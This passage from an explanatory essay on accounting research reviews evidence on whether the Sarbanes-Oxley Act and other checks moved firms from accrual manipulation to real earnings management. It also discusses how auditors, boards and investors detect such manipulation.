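Foreign companies offer another control group. The Act covers those that list their shares on an American exchange, but not those whose shares trade in the United States only through less formal arrangements. Litvak uses this difference to study risk-taking. She compares foreign companies covered by the Act with similar companies that are not listed in the United States, then checks whether the same gap appears for the companies with less formal arrangements. The second comparison removes the effects of events that hit all foreign companies with American investors, such as the loss of confidence after Enron.

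In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Corporate Investment*, Kang, Liu and Qi (2009) estimated the rates at which American and British managers discount future returns when deciding whether to invest. After 2002 the rate rose significantly in the United States and did not change in Britain. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, a return of $100 in five years is worth $62 today, while at 12% it is worth $57, so a manager with the higher rate turns down more long-term projects.

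One would expect this if American managers had become more willing to sacrifice the future for this year's profit, but also if they had become more afraid of risk. Britain had no Enron or WorldCom of its own, so the comparison cannot separate the Act's effects from those of the scandals that led to it.

For accruals, comparisons with foreign companies suggest that enforcement mattered more than the text of the law. *The Impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Quality and the Cross-Listing Decision* finds that the Act affected earnings quality more at American companies than at foreign companies listed in the United States, and that the foreign companies' earnings quality did not improve. *Cross-Listing and Earnings Management Surrounding SOX* (2010) finds larger absolute discretionary accruals at foreign companies listed there than at matched American ones, and attributes the difference to a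 lack of enforcement against the foreign companies. Foreign companies differ in many other ways, including the accounting rules they follow at home, but they should have improved too if signing a certificate had been enough to change behaviour.

### A verdict on each half

Accrual-based earnings management was probably lower after the Act than in 2000 and 2001, but it is doubtful that it was lower than in the late 1990s. Any improvement may have faded after 2006. The Act very likely contributed to the fall. The threshold studies give good evidence that section 404 restrained accruals at small companies, but little evidence about the large companies that most people had in mind in 2002. The fear that followed Enron and Andersen explains the sharp fall between 2001 and 2003 at least as well as the new law does.

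The claim that real earnings management rose is weaker. The best evidence for it is that production costs rose in the original data, and Wilson found the same pattern at firms near two of the three targets. It seems somewhat more likely than not that some of these firms overproduced or discounted more after 2001. The evidence that managers cut more research or advertising to reach their targets is poor, because the result changes direction with the choice of controls.

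Whether the Act caused any such rise is still an open question. The threshold and foreign comparisons are best suited to answering it, but they measured accruals, patents, investment and risk-taking. A direct test would take companies close to an earnings target and compare those just above the $75 million threshold with those just below it, looking at abnormal production costs and research cuts that were later reversed. The samples would be small and the measures are noisy, so the test could easily miss an actual shift.

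## Do tighter checks cause the same shift in other settings?

Many other checks have applied to only some companies, unlike most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so researchers can compare companies that faced a check with those that didn't. In several of these settings, real earnings management rose as accrual manipulation fell. It did not rise in the one large experiment, but there is serious doubt that the experiment affected managers at all.

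### What a manager can still change in January

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether managers treat the two methods as substitutes. The test relies on managers still being able to adjust accruals after the financial year ends in December. Suppose a manager planned to save $1 million by cutting research but learns in January that she saved only $600,000. If the methods are substitutes, she should use accruals to raise reported earnings by the missing $400,000.

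Zang studied 6,680 firm-years from 1987 to 2008, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where she worked. All came from firms suspected of managing earnings to reach one of the three usual targets. These firms had lower discretionary accruals when real earnings management had raised profit by more than expected, and higher ones when it had raised profit by less.

She also asked what makes each method costly. The circumstances and results below are hers, while the last column gives the usual reasoning.

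| Circumstance | Method firms used more | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closer regulatory scrutiny, as after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Real | A doubtful estimate is riskier |
| Accrual manipulation in earlier years | Real | Earlier accruals reverse and leave less room for new ones |
| Short operating cycle | Real | Customers pay sooner, so a wrong estimate shows sooner |
| Weak position in the industry | Accrual | The firm cannot afford to lose more ground |
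| Poor financial health | Accrual | A cut to the business could do lasting damage |
| Close attention from institutional investors | Accrual | These investors may notice a harmful cut |
| High tax rate | Accrual | Cutting research raises this year's tax, but changing an estimate often doesn't |

These results fit the cost model well, because firms avoided whichever method was more expensive for them. The evidence on timing is harder to judge, because it comes only from firms that landed just above a target. Suppose every firm is $2 million short of its target, and real actions and accruals each add either nothing or $2 million by chance. Only firms that got $2 million from one method and nothing from the other would land exactly on the target. Among those firms, the two methods would look like perfect substitutes even though no manager had substituted one for the other.

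Researchers can try to correct for this by first estimating how likely each firm is to end up in the suspect group, though the correction is only as reliable as that estimate. Rahmani and Ramsheh (2014), in *Trade-off between Accrual-based Earnings Management and Real Activities Manipulation*, applied this correction to 208 suspect firm-years in Iran. They found the same adjustment of accruals to real actions, but concluded only that managers "somewhat" trade off the methods according to cost.

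Results from other countries don't always agree with Zang's list. Gao, Gao and Wang (2017), in *Trade-off between real activities earnings management and accrual-based manipulation*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2012. As expected, companies in places with weaker legal enforcement used more accruals. But heavily indebted companies used more real earnings management, whereas Zang's financially weak firms favoured accruals. Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, goes further and concludes that the methods are complements, meaning firms use more of both together.

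Li's result contradicts the shift less than it appears to, because managers with larger shortfalls use more of both methods, as in the cost model. The two can therefore rise and fall together across firms, even if stricter auditing would push each manager from accruals towards research cuts. To isolate the effect of a check, we need cases in which it changed while the pressure on managers stayed the same.

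### The short-selling experiment

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return them, making money only if the price has fallen. Short sellers therefore have good reason to look for companies with inflated profits. Until 2007, American rules made it slightly harder to sell short while a price was falling. On the New York Stock Exchange, if the last trade was at $28.05 and buyers were offering $28.00, a short seller had to wait for somebody to pay $28.05.

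In 2004 the SEC announced an experiment to find out what these rules achieved. The textbook chapter *Natural experiments revisited* explains that the SEC ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, by trading volume on each exchange and picked every third one. From May 2005 until the summer of 2007, the price rules didn't apply to short sales of these pilot companies' shares. This way of choosing companies was very unlikely to favour those that manage their earnings, though it wasn't strictly random.

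Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that discretionary accruals fell at the pilot companies during the experiment. These companies also became less likely to beat an earnings target by a small margin. Both changes disappeared when the experiment ended.

Chen and Wu (2021), in *Short Selling Threat and Real Activity Manipulation*, then tested whether the pilot companies had switched to real methods. They measured how much more the pilot companies changed from 2001–2003 to 2005–2007 than the other companies did.

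| Measure | Difference in change, % of assets |
|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | −1.4 |
| Abnormal production costs | −2.6 |
| Abnormal cash flow | +1.4 |
| Abnormal discretionary expenses | Not significant |

Taken at face value, the results show that both kinds of earnings management fell. Chen and Wu had thought the result could go either way. Managers might switch to real methods because these are harder to detect and hurt the share price later. But short sellers can make money without proving misconduct, for example by pointing out that a company's warehouses are full of unsold goods. *Earnings quality and short selling* adds that real earnings management hurts share prices with a delay, which gives short sellers a reason to target companies that use it. If a check makes both methods riskier, some managers may stop trying to reach the target. This fits Fang and colleagues' data,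 in which fewer companies narrowly reached it.

There are some reasons to doubt these numbers, though. Accruals are profit minus cash flow, so the 1.4% fall in accruals and the 1.4% rise in cash flow may be largely the same change counted twice. Chen and Wu's main tests also cover only 487 of the 986 pilot companies on the SEC's list, because they left out banks and utilities and needed data that many companies lacked. In a version of the cash-flow test that adjusted for each year, the result was significant at the 10% level rather than the 1% level.

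The fall in production costs is also surprisingly large. It is more than the whole rise in these costs between 2001 and 2003 in Cohen, Dey and Lys's data, which was 2.0% of assets. It is hard to believe that managers changed their behavior this much because short sellers could trade a few minutes sooner.

### Did the experiment change anything?

Black, Desai and colleagues (2024) make this argument in detail in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*. By 2005, the price rules delayed short sales by only minutes on most of the exchanges that still applied them. The smallest price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, and trading systems with about 40% of the volume in Nasdaq companies did not apply the rules at all. An investor who has studied a company's accounts and expects its shares to fall over the next year has little reason to care about a delay of minutes.

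Black and colleagues checked whether the experiment had worked as the later studies assumed. They found no increase in short positions at the pilot companies and no fall in their share prices relative to the others. If the rules had been holding short sellers back, the remaining companies should have seen the same changes when the SEC dropped the rules for everyone in 2007, but they did not.

Managers could still have feared short sellers who never came, and Fang and colleagues rely on this explanation. Black and colleagues could not test it directly, so they searched the business press and read every letter the SEC received about the experiment and the later repeal. They found no opposition from managers. By contrast, managers had appealed to Congress in 1993 when accounting rule-makers proposed to count employee stock options as an expense. If the threat from short sellers had been serious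 enough to change how companies ran their factories, managers would probably have complained about it.

Black and colleagues then repeated four prominent studies, including the one by Fang and colleagues, with a sample closer to the SEC's own. They found minimal support for the published results. In a later working paper, *The Road to False Positives*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2025) counted over 80 studies that report that the experiment indirectly affected companies. They re-examined ten of them, using a simple method that removes lasting differences between companies and changes common to all companies in a year. None of the ten main results held up. When they followed the published methods as closely as they could, they still mostly found no effect.

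Fang and colleagues have not accepted the criticism, and *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* cites their reply to an earlier version. In their favour, accruals went back to their old level after 2007, as they should have if the effect was real. On balance, though, the experiment probably changed scrutiny very little. If so, even with random assignment, it is poor evidence that checks reduce both kinds of manipulation, and equally poor evidence against a shift.

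### When companies lose an analyst

Mergers between stockbrokers provide a more useful test. After a merger, the combined firm often has two analysts who follow the same company, and it lets one go for reasons that have little to do with that company. Irani and Oesch (2016) used these mergers in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*. Companies that lost an analyst reduced their real earnings management and increased their accrual manipulation. (Chen and Wu cite the study as evidence that analysts deter real earnings management, but it points the other way.)

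The result also means that more attention from analysts goes with less accrual manipulation and more real manipulation, the same shift that Cohen and colleagues reported. However, analysts both read the accounts and issue the forecasts that managers try to meet, so losing an analyst may reduce the pressure on a manager as well as the scrutiny. Lower pressure could explain why she cuts research less, but not why she relies more on accruals. The rise in accruals therefore suggests that the lost scrutiny mattered.

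### Comment letters and pay clawbacks

The SEC's staff read companies' filings and send the companies letters asking, for example, how they decide when to record a sale. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the staff to review every listed company at least once every three years. In *The Switch-Up*, Cunningham, Johnson, Johnson and Lisic (2020) found that after companies received such a letter, accrual-based earnings management fell and real earnings management rose.

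This setting isolates accounting scrutiny better than the Act does because companies receive letters at different times, so a recession or scandal that affects them all at once is less likely to explain the result. A letter also covers only accounting. The SEC's staff can ask for the reasoning behind a 4% default rate, but it isn't their job to ask why a company cancelled a project. However, the SEC doesn't choose recipients at random. It may look harder at companies whose results have become unusual, and those companies may be about to cut spending for other reasons.

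Clawback provisions let a company take back executives' pay after it corrects misstated accounts, much as section 304 does, and many boards adopted them voluntarily. Chen and Wu describe a 2014 study by Chan and others, which found that companies with these provisions replaced accrual manipulation with real manipulation, so total manipulation did not fall. However, a board that adopts such a provision may also be changing other things about the company, including who runs it.

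### Stronger auditors

Companies with better auditors tend to have smaller discretionary accruals, and they may also have more real earnings management. In *Is Enhanced Audit Quality Associated with Greater Real Earnings Management?*, Chi, Lisic and Pevzner (2011) studied American companies with strong reasons to raise profit, such as those that had just reached a target or were about to sell new shares. They found more real earnings management where the auditor specialised in the client's industry or charged higher fees.

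The literature on this shift is mixed, although *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities* presents it as the general message of earlier research. *Substitution between Accrual and Real Earnings Management* (Pham and Duong, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which the four largest audit firms restrained both methods, and another in which audit quality did not restrain every form of earnings management in the year a company first sold shares to the public.

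Pham and Duong's own peer-reviewed study followed 222 Vietnamese companies from the year before they joined the Ho Chi Minh City stock exchange to two years after. Better auditors appeared to restrain only accrual earnings management. Real earnings management did not clearly rise in response, and Pham and Duong report limited evidence of a trade-off between the two under outside checks such as auditors.

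Yet they found the same timing pattern as Zang, in which companies adjusted their accruals after the year ended to make up for the results of real actions. A company can therefore fit this pattern even if it doesn't cut more research when its auditor is stricter. This is a reason not to use Zang's timing result to predict what regulation will do.

All of these auditor studies are hard to interpret because companies choose their auditors. A company that plans to meet its targets by cutting research spending loses nothing by hiring a strict auditor, and it gains a reputation for honest accounts. In that case, the strict auditor would not have caused the cuts.

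### New accounting standards

In 2005, the European Union began requiring listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules, in their group accounts. *The effect of mandatory IFRS adoption on real and accrual-based earnings management activities* (Doukakis, 2014) compared European companies that had to switch with companies that had already switched voluntarily. It found that the requirement had no significant effect on either real or accrual earnings management.

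Ismail also reports no change in Egypt, which introduced new accounting standards in 2007. Egyptian companies used accruals and real actions at the same time to reach their targets, and they did not change their techniques after the new standards or after the 2011 revolution. Her comparison has no control group, but a revolution is probably one of the largest shocks a country's companies can face.

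These null results are better evidence about accounting standards than about substitution. If new standards don't make accrual manipulation harder in practice, managers have no reason to look for another method. Ewert and Wagenhofer's theory assumes that the standards restrict accruals. But a country can adopt new standards without giving its auditors or courts more power to enforce them, and managers may notice that enforcement hasn't changed.

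### Moving costs down the income statement

A manager may have options besides accruals and real actions, such as classifying ordinary expenses as unusual ones. Investors often pay less attention to final profit than to core earnings, which leave out unusual items such as the cost of closing a factory. If a firm has core earnings of $48 million and investors expect $50 million, it can record $2 million of ordinary salaries as part of a restructuring charge. This raises core earnings to $50 million without changing final profit, cash or the business itself.

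Researchers call this classification shifting. In a 2006 paper, *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, McVay found that companies with large unusual charges tended to report higher core earnings than their sales would predict, and that this improvement tended to reverse the following year. The reversal is easier to explain if managers had moved ordinary costs into the charge than if a real restructuring had made the company more efficient, because efficiency gains should last.

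Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley (2014), in *Earnings Management Constraints and Classification Shifting*, found that companies used classification shifting more when other methods were difficult, for instance when poor financial health limited real actions or when they had little flexibility left in their accruals. Like Zang, they compared companies in different circumstances rather than testing the effect of a new rule. But their results suggest that closing off both of the usual methods may still leave managers with a third.

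Classification shifting can also distort measures of real earnings management. If a company moves $2 million of salaries out of administrative expenses, its reported discretionary expenses fall by the same amount. Under Roychowdhury's formula, this would look like a spending cut even though the company still pays its employees the same. Some of the apparent shift to real methods, after the Act or in any other setting, could therefore come from companies reclassifying expenses within the income statement.

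### Making the cash match the profit

Inflated profits often come without cash, so investors treat a gap between profit and cash as a warning. In *Camouflaged Earnings Management*, Kama and Melumad (2010) argue that companies responded to the extra scrutiny after 2002 partly by closing this gap. The simplest way is factoring, which means selling customers' unpaid bills to a finance firm for immediate cash.

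For example, suppose a firm persuades customers to order $5 million of goods in March instead of April. The goods cost $3 million, so first-quarter profit rises by $2 million, but the customers will not pay until June. An attentive analyst may ask why cash has not risen too. If sales had really grown by $5 million, spread evenly over the quarter, and customers and suppliers both had 60 days' credit, then by the end of March the firm would have received $1.67 million for January's extra sales and paid $1 million for the goods, leaving it with an extra $0.67 million. The firm can therefore match the cash flow of genuine growth by selling only about $0.67 million of its customers' unpaid bills.

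The practice is older than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Kama and Melumad quote a 1995 *BusinessWeek* article about the contact lens maker Bausch & Lomb. According to the article, customers owed the company $506 million in 1993, about 90 days of sales, when accounting experts would have expected 45 to 60. The annual report showed only $385 million, largely because the company had factored $105 million. Bausch & Lomb called this a normal practice that it did not have to disclose. The SEC later accused the car-parts maker Delphi of hiding up to $325 million of factoring in 2003 and 2004. Delphi settled without admitting or denying the charges.

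Outsiders usually can't see factoring when it happens, so Kama and Melumad looked for its effects in the following quarters. Cash that a firm collects early will be missing later, so its ratio of cash flow to sales should vary more from quarter to quarter. They calculated that the accruals the modified Jones model treats as normal should also vary more, while discretionary accruals should vary less. All three changes appeared after the Act. The results were broadly the same for firms trying to reach the usual earnings targets.

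This evidence is indirect and comes from another before-and-after comparison without a control group. Kama and Melumad acknowledge that careful cash management is common and may have been a sensible response to the recession, the attacks of September 2001 and the end of the internet boom. Investors had also begun to focus more on cash flow in those years.

Even so, factoring could distort every measure in the debate. It lowers accruals, so a company that starts to sell its unpaid customer invoices will look more honest. It also raises cash flow, which hides one of the usual signs that a company is boosting sales with discounts and easy credit. Part of the fall in discretionary accruals after 2001 might therefore reflect better-hidden manipulation rather than less of it.

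### A shift from pollution data to the accounts

A check on one kind of company report may affect another. In *E vs. G*, Choi and Lai (2025) studied what happened after China introduced automatic air pollution monitoring in 2012. They compared companies in polluting industries, such as steel, cement and coal, with other companies. The polluting companies' discretionary accruals rose significantly after the change.

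*E vs G*, the conference version, suggests that automatic monitoring made pollution figures harder to falsify, so companies manipulated their accounts instead. Some might understate profit to avoid notice from officials, who may focus on large, profitable polluters, while others might overstate it to reassure investors. If this is right, checks can move manipulation into a different field.

The study's results could have more ordinary explanations. Cleaner equipment costs money, so the policy may have given managers a larger profit gap to close but left their preferred methods unchanged. Steel, cement and coal also go through strong booms and slumps, which can distort accruals even at companies that report honestly. The study would be more convincing if accruals had risen most at companies that had previously falsified their pollution data.

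### Which checks produce a shift?

The table puts the settings with a change or difference in scrutiny roughly in order of design, starting with the strongest.

| Setting | Design | Accrual manipulation | Real manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-selling experiment, United States | Near-random assignment | Fell in the original study; little support on re-examination | Fell in one study, with doubtful figures |
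| Loss of analysts after broker mergers, United States | Natural experiment | Rose when scrutiny fell | Fell when scrutiny fell |
| SEC comment letters | Changes after a letter, at different times for different companies | Fell | Rose |
| Clawback provisions | Companies chose to adopt them | Fell | Rose |
| International standards, Europe | Required adopters against voluntary ones | No significant change | No significant change |
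| Air-pollution monitoring, China | Polluting industries against others | Rose | Not studied |
| Stronger auditors, United States | Comparison between companies | Lower in most studies | Higher in several studies, but not all |
| Stronger auditors, Vietnam | Comparison between companies | Lower | No clear difference |
| New standards, Egypt | Before and after, no control group | No change | No change |

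Managers tend to shift from accrual to real earnings management when a check covers only the accounts, makes accrual manipulation harder, and leaves them with a target they still want to reach. Comment letters and clawbacks meet all three conditions. New standards in Europe and Egypt seem not to have made accrual manipulation harder, so they caused no shift. Short sellers can profit from exposing either method, so they would be less likely to cause a shift even if an experiment gave them real power.

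Vietnam doesn't fit this account, because better auditors restrained accruals there without a clear rise in real manipulation. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest rise, or some managers may have accepted a lower profit. Two of the three clearest shifts come from settings in which regulators or companies decided who would face the check, which makes it harder to tell whether the check caused the shift. The analyst study does not have this problem, so it is the best evidence that the shift can happen outside the Act.

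## Can auditors and investors see real earnings management?

Auditors and some investors notice many spending cuts and discounts, but they can rarely show that a manager was aiming at an earnings target. Even if they could, no accounting rule would forbid the decision. Researchers usually say only that real earnings management is "harder to detect", which can mean that outsiders don't see the action, that they see it but can't prove the motive, or that they see it and have no duty to object.

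The remedies differ too. More disclosure helps only when the actions are hidden. Proving a motive takes evidence from inside the company, such as emails. If nobody is responsible for objecting, somebody with authority over business decisions has to take on that responsibility.

### What the accounts reveal

| Action | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting research | Lower research spending | Which projects stopped, and why |
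| Cutting maintenance or training | Very little, because larger totals include these costs | The size of the cut |
| December discounts | Higher sales and a lower profit margin | How many of the sales would have come in January anyway |
| Overproduction | Inventory growing faster than sales | Whether managers expected to sell the goods |

Only the maintenance cut is itself hidden. If a firm reports $38 million of research spending after $40 million the year before, any reader can see that it spent $2 million less.

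Roychowdhury's definition depends on the motive, which is hard to see. Suppose a research director already has doubts about a project, the firm is $2 million short of the analysts' forecast, and the finance director cancels the project in November. Even the finance director may not know whether she acted mainly because of the doubts or the shortfall.

Motive matters less with accruals, because an auditor can challenge an estimate without proving why the manager chose it. If the manager assumed a 4% default rate, the auditor can show that 6% of similar debts went unpaid and insist on a correction. Auditors can't check research spending this way, because nobody knows the correct amount.

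### What an auditor certifies

PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the American standard on audit reports, allows an auditor to give a clean opinion if the financial statements as a whole present the company fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect an investor's decision. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* adds that the statements are management's own and that an audit does not relieve management of its responsibilities.

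The auditor of the firm that cut research has to establish that the firm spent the $38 million it reported spending, which it did. Chi, Lisic and Pevzner point out that real earnings management cannot influence the auditor's opinion if the company properly discloses it. *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management After Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) predicts that the SEC's staff will also give such transactions less attention.

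There are good reasons for this limit. An auditor can test an estimate of bad debts against accounting rules and past defaults, but to judge a decision to cancel a drug project, she would need to know the chemistry and the market. If she could veto the cancellation, she would also share responsibility for results she later has to audit.

Overproduction is a partial exception, because she can question the value of the unsold goods.

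### What auditors do when they notice

Commerford, Hermanson and colleagues interviewed 20 experienced auditors, 19 of them partners, for *Real Earnings Management* (2016). The auditors knew the common techniques and usually spotted them by comparing the accounts with their expectations, talking to managers or drawing on their knowledge of the business. But they found real earnings management harder to detect than accrual manipulation, and typically thought companies' written explanations of it were inadequate.

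Most of the auditors worried about real earnings management mainly because managers who would cut research to reach a short-term target might also be manipulating their estimates, which the auditors considered the more significant problem. They responded by questioning the client, becoming more sceptical and changing their audit procedures, and a few cases could end in resignation. Some had seen a shift from accruals to real actions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This is useful first-hand support, though it comes from a handful of people recalling events of a decade earlier.

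In *The Effect of Real Earnings Management on Auditor Scrutiny*, Commerford, Hatfield and Houston (2018) ran an experiment to test whether the suspicion affects audit decisions. They varied whether auditors saw signs of real earnings management at a client, then had them deal with a disagreement over one of management's estimates in an unrelated part of the accounts. According to Commerford's dissertation, *How and why does real earnings management affect auditors' evaluations* (2015), the disputed amounts were too small to be material by size alone. In some versions, correcting the estimate could make the client miss its target.

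Auditors who had seen real earnings management were more likely to insist on a correction, whether or not the target was at stake. They considered the operating decisions aggressive, concluded that the managers were aggressive too, and proposed larger adjustments. A finance director who cancels a project in November may therefore find it harder to persuade the auditor to accept her 4%.

The earlier cost model left this out because it gave the two methods separate costs. Suppose using both arouses suspicion and adds 0.5*ar* to the manager's cost. She still needs 10 of extra profit.

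| Cost of accruals | Real actions, no suspicion | Real actions, with suspicion | Total cost, no suspicion | Total cost, with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_a = 1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| c_a = 3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 85.7 | 97.9 |

The auditor's suspicion penalises mixing the two methods, so at first the manager relies more heavily on accruals, the easier one. Once stricter checks raise c_a to 3, she cuts nearly as much research as she would have without the auditor's suspicion. Suspicion does not prevent the shift if she is determined to reach the target, but it makes the target harder to reach, so more managers should give up.

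In practice, auditors seldom know for certain whether a client is engaging in real earnings management. *Auditor Sensitivity to Real Earnings Management* (2018), a related experiment, accounted for this uncertainty by giving each of 113 highly experienced auditors a case in which real earnings management was explicit, ambiguous or absent. The client had either beaten or missed the analysts' forecast.

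In the explicit case, auditors responded regardless of the client's results. They thought less of management's ethical standards, were more likely to raise the matter with the audit committee and were less likely to keep the client. They responded to the ambiguous case only when the client had beaten the forecast.

That seems a reasonable way to judge, since a cut looks less like manipulation if the firm missed its forecast anyway. But an honest firm that drops a failing project in a good quarter will attract the same suspicion. The experiment also had only about 19 auditors for each of the six versions of the case, so it could have missed a weaker response to the ambiguous cut.

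### Higher fees and resignations

An auditor who can't object to real earnings management in her report can still charge a higher fee. Sohn and Shim (2018), in *The Effects of SOX and Internal Control Weaknesses*, give two reasons she might. Real earnings management makes accrual manipulation harder to find, so the audit takes more work. And if managers use both methods, the share price may rise further and then fall further, which makes shareholders more likely to sue the auditor.

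They compared fees at 3,184 American companies from 2000 to 2008, controlling for size, complexity and risk. The table gives the difference in fees, calculated from their coefficients, between the tenth of companies with the least apparent earnings management and the tenth with the most.

| Type of earnings management | 2000–2001 | 2002–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Real | 7.3% | 11.6% |

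The median company paid its auditor $741,500, so 11.6% is about $86,000. That is a small price for $2 million of profit.

Sohn and Shim conclude that auditors learned to recognise real earnings management after the Act, but their figures don't establish this. In the later period, the premium for real earnings management was significantly larger than the premium for accruals, but its rise from 7.3% to 11.6% could easily be due to chance. Their measure also counts both unusually high and unusually low spending as manipulation. It averages 44% of a company's assets, and very little of that can be manipulation. Companies with unusual costs may simply be harder to audit.

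Greiner, Kohlbeck and Smith avoided the second problem by looking only at real actions that raise profit. In *Relationship between Aggressive Real Earnings Management and Current and Future Audit Fees* (2017), they found that these actions were associated with higher audit fees in the same year and afterwards, except for abnormal cuts in selling, general and administrative costs. The exception matters because these costs include much of the spending that executives say they would cut first. A company cutting its overheads may also bargain harder with its auditor, which would hide any fee premium.

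*The differential effect of accrual-based and real earnings management on audit fees* covers 24 countries and also finds that auditors charge a higher premium for real earnings management than for accrual-based earnings management. Strong legal systems raised both premiums, as one would expect if auditors were charging for the risk of lawsuits.

Kim and Park (2014), in *Real Activities Manipulation and Auditors' Client-Retention Decisions*, found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients with signs of real earnings management, especially where it had helped the client just reach a target. Overproduction was an exception, possibly because an auditor can deal with excess stock within the audit by demanding a write-down, but can respond to a cancelled project only by resigning.

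After their auditors resigned, the clients tended to hire smaller ones. A resignation may therefore protect the auditor without restraining the manager. The pattern itself is also open to some doubt, because a similar one disappeared after Srivastava's corrections.

Short of resigning, an auditor can warn that a weak company may not survive. Xu, Dao and Wu (2018), in *The effect of real activities manipulation on going concern audit opinions*, studied financially distressed companies and concluded that auditors reported more conservatively in response to aggressive real earnings management. But companies close to failure also cut spending because they are running out of money, so the auditors may have been responding to the shortage of money instead.

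Auditors dislike real earnings management, but studies disagree on whether industry specialists reduce it. As the previous section described, Chi and colleagues found more of it at specialists' clients. *Auditor Industry Specialization and Real Earnings Management* (Hsu, 2022) examined companies that kept the same auditor and found that their real earnings management fell significantly when that auditor became an industry leader by winning other clients. This is the better design because the companies had not sought out a specialist. *Do Industry Specialist Audit Firms Influence Real Earnings Management?* (2023) also found less of it at Malaysian companies with specialist auditors.

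The individual auditor may also matter. In British data from 2009 to 2016, *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities* links female audit partners to less accrual manipulation, but not to more real earnings management. So a stricter audit does not always push managers towards real earnings management.

### Telling the board

Directors, unlike auditors, have authority over business decisions. They can ask why a project stopped, and can dismiss a chief executive without proving anything to a court. But they get most of their information from the executives they supervise, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Boards Use Auditor-Provided, Non-Public Information in Overseeing Management* (2022) explains. The auditor is an independent source and must tell the audit committee about misstatements that management corrected at the auditor's request. These reports will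 not include a cut to research spending, because it is not a misstatement.

*Auditors and the Deterrence of Operational Opportunism* (Buchanan, Commerford and Wang, 2018) reports three experiments with corporate managers that tested what would happen if auditors did pass on such observations. It was published in 2021 as *Auditor actions and the deterrence of manager opportunism*. When managers expected the auditor only to ask more questions and do more tests, they manipulated accruals less and real activities more. When they also expected the auditor to discuss what she saw with the board, they did less of both.

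This is the most direct evidence that scrutiny of the accounts can cause the shift, because the researchers changed only what the managers expected. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and nobody's bonus depended on them. A real board may also want the company to reach its target as much as the manager does.

The board made a difference only when the manager's operating decision differed from what similar companies were doing. In a downturn, when every competitor is cutting research, a manager can cut hers to reach a target and justify it by pointing to the competitors. Roychowdhury's models would not detect her cut either, because they compare each firm with its industry.

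### What investors and analysts notice

Investors can sell their shares on suspicion alone. Roychowdhury found that suspect firms show weaker signs of manipulation when institutions own more of their shares, which suggests that large investors have some influence. Sohn and Shim cite a 2013 study by Kim and Sohn in which shareholders demanded a higher return from companies with more real earnings management, as they did from companies with more accrual manipulation.

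They also cite Mizik and Jacobson (2007), who studied companies that were about to sell new shares. These companies cut marketing to lift the share price, and the shares later did badly. If buyers had understood the cuts, the price should not have risen. Both findings can be right, because investors can charge every company with unusual costs a little extra and still be fooled by one of them.

It is uncertain how much investors influence real earnings management, and the short-selling experiment can't be used to measure it because it probably did little to change scrutiny. Analysts may even increase real earnings management, since companies that lost an analyst after a broker merger did less of it.

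### Why a pattern across firms proves nothing about one

Researchers can detect real earnings management by averaging across many firms, because unrelated differences between the firms tend to cancel. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, abnormal production costs had a standard deviation of 31% of assets. The standard error of a group's average falls with the square root of the number of firms, so if a group overproduces by 2% of assets, about 960 firms are enough to reduce the standard error to 1% and detect the overproduction. Detecting an effect as small as the firm's $2 million shortfall, which is 0.4% of its assets, would take about 24,000 similar firms. Even then, averaging would not remove a flaw in the measure that affects every firm the same way.

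The same data are almost useless for judging a single firm. Suppose 15% of firms overproduce by 2% of assets, the rest don't, and ordinary differences between firms follow a bell curve with the same 31% spread. If a firm's production costs are one standard deviation above normal, the probability that it is an overproducer rises from 15% to 15.8%.

An auditor knows the client far better than a researcher with a database. If her knowledge reduced the spread from 31% to 3%, a firm one standard deviation above normal would have a 22% chance of being an overproducer. That would justify asking questions, but hardly an accusation. The calculation also covers only whether the firm made too many goods, not why.

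### Would better disclosure or detection software help?

Disclosure could help outsiders see some of the cuts that are now hidden from them. A company might have to report maintenance and training separately, or explain any large departure from its own budget in the last quarter. The auditors whom Commerford and colleagues interviewed would presumably welcome this, given their low opinion of the existing explanations. Disclosure would not show the motive for a cut, because a manager who cancels a project to reach a target can nearly always cite changing priorities as a plausible reason.

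Machine-learning detection software has a more basic problem, because it must be trained on known examples of manipulation. SEC enforcement cases supply some for accruals but almost none for real earnings management. Designers could instead train the software on firms with abnormal costs, but it would then learn to flag old companies with small research budgets, as the existing measures do.

Firms would also adapt to any signal they knew about. If the software flagged research cuts in the fourth quarter, a manager could make them in the second. The factoring after 2002 that Kama and Melumad inferred may have been such an adaptation.

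## What did real earnings management cost, and was the reform still worthwhile?

A shift from accruals to real actions can leave a company's owners worse off even if managers manipulate less in total, because a cancelled project may never be restarted. Studies of later performance suggest that some real earnings management does this damage, but they disagree about how common it is and have no agreed figure for the loss per dollar of extra profit. The case for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act depends mostly on how much fraud it prevented. By one estimate, preventing about one fraud in ten would have covered companies' compliance costs.

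### A changed estimate and a cancelled project

When the finance director of the firm that is $2 million short of its target lowers the default estimate from 5% to 4%, she moves profit from next year to this year without making the firm richer or poorer. Anyone who buys shares in between may pay too much, but the seller gains what the buyer loses.

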